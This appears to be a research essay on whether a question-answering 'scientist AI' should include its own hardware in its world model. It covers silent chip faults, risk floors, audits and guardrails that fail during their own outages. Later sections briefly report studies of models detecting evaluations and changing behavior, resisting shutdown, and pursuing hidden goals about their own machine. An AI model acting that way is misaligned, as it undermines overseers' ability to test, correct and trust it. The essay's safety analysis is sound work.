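| Chip recall | Underestimates demand for replacement chips; sees no effect on the grid | Explains the fall in demand by the weather or the economy | Right about chips and demand; has no reason to doubt its own past answers |
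| Cooling loss | Expects no effect | Expects demand to stay high while the machines shut down | Can forecast the shutdown, but not that its answers will stop |
| Planned shutdown | Right about the grid while the center is off, by accident | Overestimates the risk of a shortfall (37% instead of 0.04%) | Right about the grid; forecasts answers for days when no machine will be running to give them |

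## Hardware faults that corrupt the answer itself

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty processor gives a wrong result and raises no error. Users notice when a data center burns down or loses power because its answers stop, but a faulty processor can keep running and give them wrong answers that look like any others. A system whose world model leaves out its own hardware cannot allow for such faults, so it reports wrong numbers as confidently as right ones.

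### Processors that miscalculate

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of Google's processor cores, the separate calculating units within a chip, kept running but occasionally gave wrong results. Software designers usually assume that a broken processor stops. Manufacturing tests had missed the defects. The paper calls these cores "mercurial", and SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes its estimate of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". The defect can sit in one small part of a core, so a minor change to a program can make the program much more or less reliable.

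One of these cores encrypted data incorrectly but made a matching error when decrypting, so data it both encrypted and decrypted came back intact. Decrypting the core's encrypted data elsewhere produced gibberish.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced the loss of files from a database at Facebook, now Meta, to core 59 of a single machine. Before unpacking a compressed file, the software calculated the file's size, and it skipped any file whose size came out as zero. Core 59 always calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156 (rounded down), yet it got 1.1⁵² right. It also made errors that were not zeros, such as giving 32,809 for 1.1¹⁰⁷ instead of 26,854. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong, and the engineers had to reduce 430,000 lines of machine-level code to 60 to find the faulty instruction.

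Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent faults. That fits the rate of about one machine in 1,000 that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes to Meta. Earlier studies, which injected artificial faults, put such errors at about one in a million. Most of those studies looked at stray radiation, which flips a bit once without damaging the chip. Facebook's faults were in the chips themselves, and its engineers could reproduce them.

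### Faulty chips in AI training

Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so even rare defects turn up. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), or about one every three hours. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Google estimated that corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, though both companies' figures include only the corruption that somebody noticed.

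In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage unnoticed corruption does. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service for failing tests for silent faults, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both. Healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

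In the first experiment, researchers compared the output of each part of the model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, then overwrote the faulty values with the healthy ones so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors under these conditions. The worst machine got about 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, and some wrong values on other machines were off by more than 100 times the correct value.

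The effect on training was surprisingly small. Errors in the gradient, which sets how training adjusts the model's weights, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When Ma and colleagues let errors build up, the weights drifted away from those on a healthy machine, but the training loss, the usual measure of progress, stayed nearly identical. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines did about as well as the healthy one, and disagreed with it no more often than two healthy runs given the data in different orders disagreed with each other.

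The exception was a model that got every question in a reading-comprehension test wrong after fine-tuning on a faulty machine, while the model from the healthy machine got 91% right. The faulty machine's model had no time to recover because its loss jumped shortly before training ended. A later study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, also used real faulty hardware and found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

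Anyone would notice a model that gets every answer wrong. The effect of the drifting weights is harder to judge, because Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary questions and did not test whether very small probabilities stayed correct, as a scientist AI would need them to.

Screening does not reliably keep bad chips out. *SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production cluster, reports that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. Many of the faults developed as the chips aged, and they appeared only when particular parts of the chip handled particular data. Some of Ma and colleagues' machines had also been healthy when they entered service.

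### Wrong answers after training

There is less evidence about faults that occur while a trained model is answering. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected faults at random into the instructions a GPU runs at that stage, 4,000 times for each model. Some faults crashed the program, which a user would notice, but others silently let it finish with an incorrect result.

Bronson's *Core dump epidemiology* describes a case close to this stage at OpenAI, in which a service that finds relevant data for ChatGPT while it answers was crashing. His team first ruled out faulty hardware, because the crashes came from several regions and several types of machine. The team then sorted a year's worth of crashes with a script and found two unrelated problems, an 18-year-old software bug and a single machine whose processor, in Bronson's words, "just didn't do math correctly". Weeks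 of stress tests failed to reproduce the machine's errors, but the crashes stopped when the team removed it.

The best-documented case of wrong answers reaching users involved no faulty chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software and configuration errors that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- **Requests went to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 reached servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.
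- **Improbable words became probable.** A misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.
- **The most probable word disappeared.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step then picks one. A compiler bug made a shortcut in that step sometimes drop the top candidate. If the model gave "no" a probability of 99%, the program could discard "no" and choose among the rest.

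The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Ma and colleagues saw something similar in hardware. One machine produced wrong gradients at every step but rarely made an error when they checked each intermediate result, probably because the checks slowed the chips and reduced the strain on them.

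Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake later in its reply. Anthropic investigated only after users complained. A system that returns a single probability can't correct a mistake later in its answer.

### What a fault does to a reported risk

Suppose a system reports a probability *r* that some action will cause harm. Let *e* be the chance that a fault has made the report uninformative, and let *b* be the base rate, the share of such actions that cause harm. The true chance of harm is then

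$$P(\text{harm})=(1-e)\,r+e\,b$$

If the report is trustworthy, the risk is the reported figure, and if a fault has made it worthless, the best remaining guess is the base rate. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case. For example, if the reported risk is one in a million, one answer in 1,000 is faulty, and the base rate is 10%, the trustworthy case contributes just under 0.000001 and the faulty case contributes 0.0001. The true risk is then about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the reported figure.

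The second term does not depend on the report. If the system had reported one in a billion, the risk would still be about one in 10,000. Faults hardly change a larger reported risk, such as 5%, which becomes 5.005%. A forecaster can therefore look well calibrated on everyday questions and still be badly wrong about the rare disasters for which people most want a reliable number.

A model that leaves out its own hardware in effect sets *e* to zero. It may still include its data center as an ordinary building, along with the fact that one processor in 1,000 miscalculates, and correctly forecast how many processors the building's owner will have to replace. But nothing in the model connects that rate to the answer it is giving.

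The value of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Facebook's figure counts defective machines rather than wrong answers, and core 59 got most of its calculations right. The rate implied by the Llama 3 figures is much lower, at six incidents in about 21 million GPU-hours (16,384 × 54 × 24), or one per 3.5 million. For an answer that takes ten GPU-hours, *e* would be about three in a million, and the risk in the example would rise only from 1 to 1.3 in a million. However, Meta counted only corruption bad enough to interrupt training. Software errors can also be far more common than hardware faults, as they were in Anthropic's worst hour, though most of the misrouted requests probably got a poorer answer rather than a worthless one. One in 1,000 seems too high for the chips alone, but plausible for everything that can go wrong between a trained model and its user.

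It also matters what kind of wrong number a fault tends to produce, because *e* in the formula is the chance of a fault *given the number reported*. Suppose a sound system reports a risk of one in a million or less for 1% of questions, and a faulty one does so half of the time because, like core 59, it often returns zero. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty, the chance that a very low report comes from a fault is

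$$\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999\times0.01}\approx4.8\%$$

With a base rate of 10%, the true risk is then about one in 200. If faulty answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one in a million of them would be that low, and the correction would be negligible. Doing this calculation properly requires knowing how the hardware fails.

### Why more thinking does not help

A cautious system might check its work for errors, but the check would run on the same chips. Core 59 gave the same wrong answers in three runs out of three, and the Google core's faulty encryption went undetected when the same core decrypted the data. Repeating a calculation on one machine catches a temporary fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but not a defect that causes the same error whenever the data is the same. The risk also grows with the length of the calculation. If each hour of computing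 carries a small, independent risk of a fault, ten hours carry about ten times as much.

Training the system for accuracy does not teach it to allow for faults in its last step either. When the chips work, *r* is the best number to report, and a proper scoring rule rewards reporting it. When the last step fails, the output is wrong whatever the system has learned. The system could learn to give less weight to suspicious values from earlier steps, but only if its training included faults in those steps.

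If the system's world model included its own chips, it could apply the formula and report one in 10,000. This would correct its confidence on average, but it would not show which answers were bad, and a fault could still change the number after the adjustment.

### Checks by other machines

The most direct check is to compute the answer again on a different machine before releasing it. If one machine in 1,000 is faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that both machines are faulty is one in a million. Even if two faulty machines always agreed on the same wrong answer, the second term of the formula would fall from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. The check would have caught both core 59 and the encryption error. It requires that working machines give identical results, which Ma and colleagues achieved by using the same compiler on the same type of hardware.

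That similarity also weakens the check, because identical machines running the same program share its bugs. Comparing two TPU servers would not necessarily reveal Anthropic's compiler bug, even though the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Comparing different types of hardware catches more errors, but different types round numbers differently, so operators have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. Recomputing answers cannot detect corruption that entered the weights during training, because every machine loads the same weights.

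Catching that corruption requires checks during training. Ma and colleagues suggest an extra set of chips that repeats the work of a different part of the cluster at each step and compares the gradients. Others try to repeat less of the work:

- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious changes to the weights and recompute only the latest step when they find one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with artificial faults.
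- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that faults did lasting damage in one path of the model's attention calculation, the part that determines how strongly each word bears on the others. They recompute that path and monitor the rest, which adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.
- Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a two-stage detector that runs during training, with lessons from 35 million GPU-hours.

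Operators can also keep a record of the answers that users received and recompute a sample later. This is too late to stop a bad answer, but it can catch errors made at any point before the answer was recorded, including misrouted requests and errors in choosing the next word. If the system chooses words at random, the record must include the random numbers. Suppose a faulty machine gives 10,000 answers a day, ten of them wrong, and an audit recomputes 1% of them. The audit has about a 10% chance of finding an error on a given day, but a 95% chance within a month. Operators can then sort the mismatches by machine, as Bronson's team sorted its crashes, to see which machine to remove and which past answers to doubt.

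Wyeth's hardened AIXI makes the same kind of check on its own past actions and learns about its circuits from any mismatch. A system that takes no actions and receives no reward learns about a mismatch only if somebody adds the recorded and recomputed answers to its data. It can then learn an error rate, but it gets no reward for repairing anything, so its operators have to do that.

### Checksums and a risk floor

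Checking arithmetic for errors takes less computation than repeating the whole calculation. Data-center memory usually stores extra bits that reveal a flipped bit, but these protect only the stored numbers, not the circuits that add and multiply them. A checksum can detect errors in the arithmetic. For example, multiplying the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6) gives 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Multiplying the table's column sums, 4 and 6, by 5 and 6 and adding the results also gives 56. If a faulty chip returned 17 and 38, they would add up to 55, which doesn't match.

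Ma and colleagues tried this method on their faulty machines, but it did not detect corruption reliably. One likely difficulty is that neural networks use rounded numbers, so the two totals differ slightly even on a sound chip, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also lets small errors through. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the best option.

The last remedy is to add a fixed floor, *e* × *b*, to every reported risk. With the numbers above, a report of one in a million becomes about one in 10,000, and so does a report of zero from a broken core. A simple program on a separate machine should add the floor, so that a fault that corrupts the report cannot also remove the floor. The floor detects no faults and cannot correct an answer that is wrong by more than the floor, such as a report of 1% when the truth is 60%, but it applies even to faults that every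 other check has missed.

A floor on risk estimates hides real differences between small risks. A guardrail that blocks anything above one in 100,000 would block everything if the floor were one in 10,000. Operators would have to show that faults are rarer before lowering the floor, and the audits can provide the evidence. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all match when other machines recompute them, operators can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers are faulty in a way the comparison can detect. To lower the floor to one in a million with a base rate of 10%, the fault rate must be below one in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 matching answers in a row.

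## Whether the omission is harmless in a system that never acts

A scientist AI only answers questions, so its wrong probabilities do damage only when somebody relies on them. Its designers might therefore leave its hardware out of the world model and accept some bad forecasts about one region's grid. Whether that is reasonable depends on who uses the answers and what for.

### The case for leaving the hardware out

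AIXI might lift the anvil because it values information that helps it choose better actions later. A system that only answers questions has no such use for information. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fitted all past observations equally well, their scientist AI would average the two predictions without looking for an experiment to settle the question. If one theory implies that a falling anvil would stop the system's answers and the other implies that it wouldn't, the system reports a 50% chance that the answers would stop and doesn't try to have the anvil dropped to find out.

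The omission might also make the system safer. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer protects its program because its world model represents the program as something the world can change. A system with no data center in its world model cannot predict that a power cut would stop it. Suppose such a system somehow came to prefer staying switched on, and a town asked it whether closing an old substation was safe, when that substation supplied the system's power. To act on the preference, the system would have to exaggerate the danger of closing the substation, but it would have no information connecting the substation with itself.

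In a related argument from 2025, Bengio and colleagues define the scientist AI as a machine with "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals. In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances*, which are the actions open to it. Situational awareness arises from all three together, because it requires senses to observe one's place in the world, a lasting state that tracks a goal, and enough memory to reason about both. The scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to output a probability.

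The last argument is that people use instruments with known gaps all the time. A grid operator who knows that a forecast leaves out a steady 900 MW load can add it to the forecast.

These arguments are convincing about the danger that the anvil first illustrated. A predictor that runs no experiments will not destroy itself in one, however poor its model of itself, so V_V was right in 2014 to blame trial and error for that danger. The argument from situational awareness gives less support to the omission than it seems to. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, a system could hold a complete description of its own data center and still lack situational awareness if it has no goal and no state that lasts from one question to the next. The safety property they want therefore doesn't depend on the omission, which would at most be an extra precaution.

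### Other people act on the answers

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle affects the world through its users, and that one can even view it as an agent that acts indirectly. Similarly, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone connects it to a board and always plays the top-rated move. Bengio and colleagues list a similar risk for their own system, in which a user repeatedly asks it how to reach a goal and has other software carry out the answers.

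A scientist AI combined with a user's maximizing software has much the same structure as AIXI. The software relies on a world model that leaves out the machine, and it can lift an anvil even though the scientist AI cannot.

In a hypothetical case, a water company supplies cooling water to a factory and a data center through one main, which needs repair on a hot afternoon. The company can immediately divert the water for six hours, or it can hire pumps and wait until night, at a cost of $300,000. The operator asks a question-answering system how much damage to expect from diverting the water now. The system runs in that data center, but its world model leaves the building out.

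For the factory, the model gives a 0.1% chance of $20 million in damage, an expected loss of $20,000. The data center's reserve tank has a 10% chance of running dry within six hours. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the computers shut down in time, which costs $5 million in lost service, and a 10% chance that they overheat, which costs $200 million. The expected loss once the tank is dry is 0.9 × $5 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $24.5 million, so the overall expected loss is 10% of that, or $2.45 million.

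| World model | Expected loss from diverting now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the data center | $20,000 | $300,000 | Divert |
| With the data center | $2,470,000 | $300,000 | Wait |

The operator diverts the water, and the omission costs $2.17 million on average. The tank holds nine times out of ten, so the answer will probably look correct afterwards.

The loss comes from the changed decision rather than from the wrong number. If *L*(*d*) is the true expected loss of a decision *d*, and *d̂* is the decision that looks best in the incomplete model, the cost of the omission is

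$$C=L(\hat d)-\min_{d}L(d)$$

The omission makes the forecast wrong but causes no loss when both models favor the same decision. Here they do if the tank's chance of running dry is below about 1.1%, because diverting is then the better choice even with the data center included.

If the operator knows that the system leaves out its own building and that the building is on this main, a rough correction is enough, since she should wait if her estimate for the tank is anything above 1.1%. A general warning that the system omits its own hardware is much less useful. Suppose she doesn't know where the system runs and puts the chance that it is on this main at 1 in 200. The correction then adds only 0.5% of $2.45 million, or about $12,000, to the expected cost of diverting, which still looks far cheaper than waiting. Although her reasoning is sound, she makes the same mistake as an operator who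 had no warning.

A real water company has a list of its customers, and an operator who checks it will see that the main supplies a large data center, even if she doesn't know what runs there. So the omission is most dangerous where the system's answer is the only information anyone uses, and automated systems are more likely than people to rely on it alone.

The problem is worse when the software compares several plans. Suppose it has to cut off one of three branches of the main. The model gives an expected loss of $20,000 for the branch that serves the factory and $50,000 for one that serves a brewery. The third branch serves the data center, but in the model it has no customers, so its expected loss is zero and the software will choose it every time. Random errors in a world model would spread the harm across the branches, but this omission directs it at the machine that the model leaves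 out.

### Why the system's own safeguards would miss it

The scientist AI's guardrail is supposed to catch dangerous answers before anyone reads them. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is a 55% probability, but the system withholds it because releasing it has a 30% chance of leading to harm.

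The same check could in principle stop the cooling accident, because it takes into account what people will do with an answer. But it uses the same Predictor, so if the data center is missing from the world model, the check finds no damage there and releases the answer. The second instance that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would have the same gap as the first.

LawZero's safety theorem does not cover this sort of accident either. Bengio and colleagues put harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes outside its scope. They argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because the harms they consider would require many underestimates of risk that fit together, and random errors seldom do. Errors caused by leaving a building out of the world model are honest, but they fit together, because the system will tend to underestimate the danger in every question about that building's water, power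 or fire protection.

The theorem also measures harm against the ideal Bayesian answer, given the data and the starting probabilities. If designers removed the building from both, the ideal answer would omit it too, and more computing power would bring the Predictor closer to the same wrong number. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this, and one of their requirements seems to rule it out. Training must give weight to every question whose released answer could change the probability of the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. If that harm is a serious industrial accident, those questions include the one about the cooling water.

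### A guardrail that cannot count its own outage

A guardrail checks actions that other systems propose, and some of those actions, even routine maintenance, can switch it off.

Suppose automated systems at an industrial site adjust valves, schedule pumps and move goods. A guardrail running on computers in Building 4 must approve each action. On average, one in 2,000 proposed actions would cause an accident, and the guardrail catches 95% of these. The systems propose 400 actions in eight hours, so the chance of an accident in that time is about 1%. A scheduling program now proposes to shut down the cooling in Building 4 for eight hours to replace a valve.

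The work itself only raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 1.1%. LawZero's 2026 design measures this increase in log-odds, where it is about 0.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 approves the work. But the guardrail's own computers have to stop without cooling. If the other systems carry on without approval, 400 actions go unchecked and the chance of an accident is about 18%. The true increase in log-odds is about 3.1, six times the threshold.

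Adding Building 4 to the model as an ordinary building doesn't fix this. The model can then predict that the computers there will stop, but not that the guardrail will stop too, unless it also includes the fact that the guardrail runs on them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. On this question the guardrail does worse than a simple scheduling program with a floor plan and a list of what runs where.

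The effect of the outage depends on how the other systems treat silence. If they act only after an explicit approval, the outage causes no unchecked actions, though it may stop the whole site. Requiring approval is usually better, but it can still be dangerous if a tank needs draining during those eight hours and the drain valve can't open without approval.

LawZero measures risk against a system that withholds every answer, so a system that never answers has no excess risk by definition. During an eight-hour outage, the guardrail gives no answers either. Bengio and colleagues note that where a guardrail decides on actions, designers need a cautious default for when a proposed action looks too risky. Designers need the same default for outages, and it has to work without the guardrail's computers.

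It seems better to handle the outage with an ordinary rule than to add the guardrail's location to its world model. With its location in the model, the guardrail would also count harm whenever someone proposed to switch it off for repair or replacement, and people need to be able to do that even when its estimate is high. The rule could be that nobody may work on Building 4 until a backup in another building has taken over. An identical backup would bring the chance of an accident back to 1.1%, while a simpler one that catches 80% of dangerous actions would leave it at about 4%.

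*AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends, on more general grounds, supplementing the Predictor's assessments with varied and "partially independent controls" so that several safeguards overlap. Even a control that runs different software is not independent in an outage unless it has its own power and cooling.

### What language models know about their own situation

The case for omission also assumes that designers can keep information about the hardware out of a trained model. Research on self-knowledge in language models gives some reason to doubt this, though the studies cover identity, training and testing rather than buildings and chips.

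*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes early tests in which models answered questions about their architecture and training, with inconclusive results. It also discusses a model whose training data apparently contained enough about OpenAI for the model to infer some plausible properties of a model that OpenAI hosts.

*Taken out of context* (2023) considers how a model could learn that it is a language model. Its training data come from a small fraction of the places and times in which people have used language, a selection that makes sense if the data are meant for a certain kind of language model. The model may also find text by similar models unusually easy to predict, and its data may include transcripts of people testing such models. In the paper's experiments, the information about a test came from descriptions of the task in the training data. A model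 could learn about its data center in the same way, from documents that describe it, even if no user mentions the building.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, measured self-knowledge on a larger scale, with more than 13,000 questions. The questions tested whether a model could recognize its own text, predict its own behavior, tell a test from real use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

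Later studies examine what models do with such knowledge. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem as evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior. They also cite 2026 work suggesting that some models may detect training, and a study by Schlatter and others of models that resist shutdown when their objectives are incomplete.

None of these abilities requires a model to identify the particular chips, building or power line it depends on. A model can recognize a test from the wording of the questions, and it can correctly state that language models run on graphics processors even if it has no information about its own. The studies show that models pick up facts about themselves that nobody set out to teach them, but they don't establish how far this extends to hardware.

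Filtering the training data would probably not keep a system from inferring that its data center exists. Suppose 10,000 documents describe the center and a filter removes 99.9% of them, leaving ten. If each of the ten independently multiplies the odds that the center exists by four, together they multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Detailed meter readings could reveal the building even if no document mentioned it.

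A scientist AI's lack of memory between questions doesn't help here, because whatever the system learned in training stays in its weights and affects every answer. The short-term plan of 2025 was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and that model would keep what it had already learned about AI companies and their data centers. LawZero's 2026 design starts from random weights, which avoids habits picked up by imitating people, but the model still learns the facts in its new training data.

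Designers have more control over whether a model has a reason to use what it knows. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* focuses mainly on systems that use information about themselves reliably and without prompting. It predicts that reinforcement learning will encourage this, because such information would help a model earn more reward on many tasks. The scientist AI is trained without that kind of reward.

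Hiding which building a system runs in may also be easier than hiding the building itself. A large data center will show up in news reports and meter readings, but fewer documents identify the systems that run there, and operators can move a system after training.

### What the knowledge would be worth to a hidden goal

Including the hardware in the model would improve forecasts, but it could also help a system that has acquired a goal nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate that risk. They argue that a hidden agenda makes a theory of the world longer and so lowers the theory's starting weight, by a factor of 1,024 if the agenda takes 10 bits to describe.

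A goal of keeping a particular machine running has to specify the machine. If the world model already contains the building and the fact that the system runs there, a few bits may be enough to do this. If it contains neither, the agenda has to include the description. A 40-bit description would lower the starting weight by a further factor of about a trillion. This is an advantage of the omission, but it disappears once the data make the building and its role worth including anyway.

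Any protection from the omission also applies only to goals that involve the machine. A hidden goal of getting a certain candidate elected requires knowing how people react to forecasts, not how chips work. LawZero's 2026 design trains the Predictor to answer questions about those reactions. Leaving out the data center while teaching the system how its answers affect people would remove only a small part of the danger.

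Anyone who relies on the omission for safety, as some passages of the 2025 proposal suggest doing, would have to show that a trained model cannot recover the missing facts from its data and that goals about the machine make up a large share of the risk.

LawZero's 2026 position is that a Predictor may know anything as long as its training is consequence-invariant. LawZero would have to show that real training has this property and that the Predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers accurately.

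Bensinger claimed that a reasoner needs to represent its own computation as a physical process. To extend this claim to a system that never acts, he would have to find serious errors that remain even when the system models its data center as an ordinary building. The guardrail's outage and faulty chips are two examples, but operators can deal with both from outside the model. V_V, who claimed that the trouble lies in irreversible trial and error, would have to account for users who run the trials on the system's behalf.

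The most promising compromise seems to be a model that includes the data center as an ordinary building but not the fact that the system runs there. Modeling the building provides nearly all the improvement in forecasts, including the right answer about the cooling water. Knowing that fact would give the system much of what it would need to pursue a hidden goal about the machine. The compromise depends on the model not inferring where the system runs, which nobody seems to have tested.

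### When the omission does no harm

The omission is harmless when the data center is irrelevant to the question, or when whoever acts on the answer has the missing fact from another source. Except where noted, the table is for a model that leaves out the data center completely.

| Type of question | A person with other information acts on the answer | Software acts on the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
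| Something the data center cannot affect, such as the shape of a protein | Harmless | Harmless |
| A regional forecast under usual conditions, such as tomorrow's peak demand | Harmless if the person adds the center's load | Harmless only if the model has the right total load, whatever it credits the load to |
| The effect of changing the region's water or power supply | Harmless if the person checks who else depends on the supply | Harmful if the center depends on it and the change could damage the center |
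| Approval of work on the system's own building | Harmless if a backup on separate power and cooling takes over first | Harmless only if the other systems stop safely when no approval arrives |
| A very small risk of a serious accident | Harmless if the person allows for faulty answers | Harmless only if a separate program adds a risk floor |
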